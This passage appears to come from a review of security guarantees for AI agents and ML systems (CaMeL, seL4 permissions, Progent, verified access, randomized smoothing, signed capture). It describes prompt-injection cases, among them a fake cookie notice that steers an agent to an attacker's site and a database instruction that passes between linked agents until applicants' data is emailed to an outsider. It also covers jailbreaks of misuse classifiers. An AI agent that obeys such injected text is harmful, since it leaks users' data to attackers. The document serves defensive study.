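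Attackers can also exploit those branches. Many plans include a step that closes a cookie notice if one appears. Foerster and colleagues drew a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked on it and went to the attacker's site. The attack influenced which part of the plan ran without adding anything to it. The researchers tried two extra checks against such attacks, and both failed in some cases.

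The guarantee can also disappear when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues linked three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to email a summary of job applicants to a coworker. A hostile instruction in the database passed into the summary. The coordinating agent included the summary in its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. On a fixed benchmark, attacks on such systems succeeded only 0.2% of the time, against 12.9% without CaMeL. A laboratory that looked only at the 0.2% could easily have missed the loss of the guarantee. No attack succeeded once the researchers restored the guarantee by making agents pass untrusted data through a separate channel.

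*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) enforces permissions in the core of an operating system and simulates an attacker who fully controls the agent. The agent can reach only the functions its task needs. The paper takes this list of functions from the benchmark's reference solutions, but in real use somebody has to work it out beforehand. Restricting functions is also not always enough, because an agent that needs to make payments could still pay the wrong person.

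Adaptive tests of such designs are rare. Narisetty and colleagues, whose company sells security tools for agents, tested Progent, which checks each action against a set of rules. Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack designed to trick the language model that writes the rules succeeded no more often, at 2.6%. But the agent ran on a small model, and the attack may have been weak. With Progent, the share of tasks completed also fell from 45% to 27%.

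### Users who ask for harmful help

CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted. That makes sense when the attacker wrote the email the agent is reading, but not when the attacker is the user. If a user asks how to make a nerve agent, the planner treats the request as legitimate. There may also be no action to block, since the harm is in the answer itself. Permissions can stop an agent from attacking a network directly, but not from writing attack code for the user to run.

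A provider can instead check who is asking. An employer's confirmation or a professional licence might distinguish a security engineer from a criminal when the text of their requests can't. Anthropic's trusted partners for Claude Mythos 5 already get access on a similar basis. If 1% of the people who want exploit code are criminals, and a check admits 95% of honest applicants and 1% of criminals, about one verified user in 9,400 is a criminal.

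Verified access is not a guarantee in the same sense as the others. Everybody outside the programme still faces a misuse classifier, and if the model behind it has the same abilities, a jailbreak gives them what verified users get. The main benefit of verified access is that the provider can block more requests from the public, because honest specialists have another way to get help. Verified users can also misuse their access or have their accounts stolen. And if the provider verifies people remotely with a selfie and a passport, the programme depends on a spoof detector, which can become less reliable as face generators improve.

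### How the guarantees lapse

| Guarantee | Attacks it rules out | Attacks it leaves open | What can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | Changes shorter than R | New masks, reworded requests | Errors in the proof or the arithmetic, tampered random numbers |
| Signed capture | Injected images without a valid signature | Fakes in front of a genuine camera | Leaked keys, compromised phones |
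| CaMeL | Actions outside the plan | Misleading text, steering between branches | Faulty software, untrusted data labelled as trusted |

The proof behind smoothing assumes exact arithmetic and properly random noise. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) describes attacks that exploit a computer's rounding errors to violate such guarantees. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) could not reproduce the attack on randomized smoothing, but it gives a version of smoothing whose proof accounts for rounding. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) considers an attacker who tampers with the random number generator, which can make the certified radius too large.

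A leaked key does more damage the more devices share it. If every phone has its own key, a thief who extracts one can sign fakes until the bank stops accepting that key. If a manufacturer put the same key in 100,000 phones, the thief can imitate any of them, and cancelling the key locks out all their owners.

These guarantees can fail all at once, whereas detectors usually get worse gradually as attacks improve. Signed capture and CaMeL both depend on software without exploitable flaws, so AI models that find software vulnerabilities make sudden failure more likely, but better face generators don't.

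A wrong assumption about who the attacker is can be harder to fix than a flaw that vendors can patch or a key they can replace, because the system may be working exactly as its designers intended. For example, if a user copies a hostile web page into a request, CaMeL's planner treats it as the user's own words. Asking users to approve risky actions offers some protection, but Narisetty and colleagues point out that attackers can target that decision too, and that people who see many approval requests get tired of checking them.
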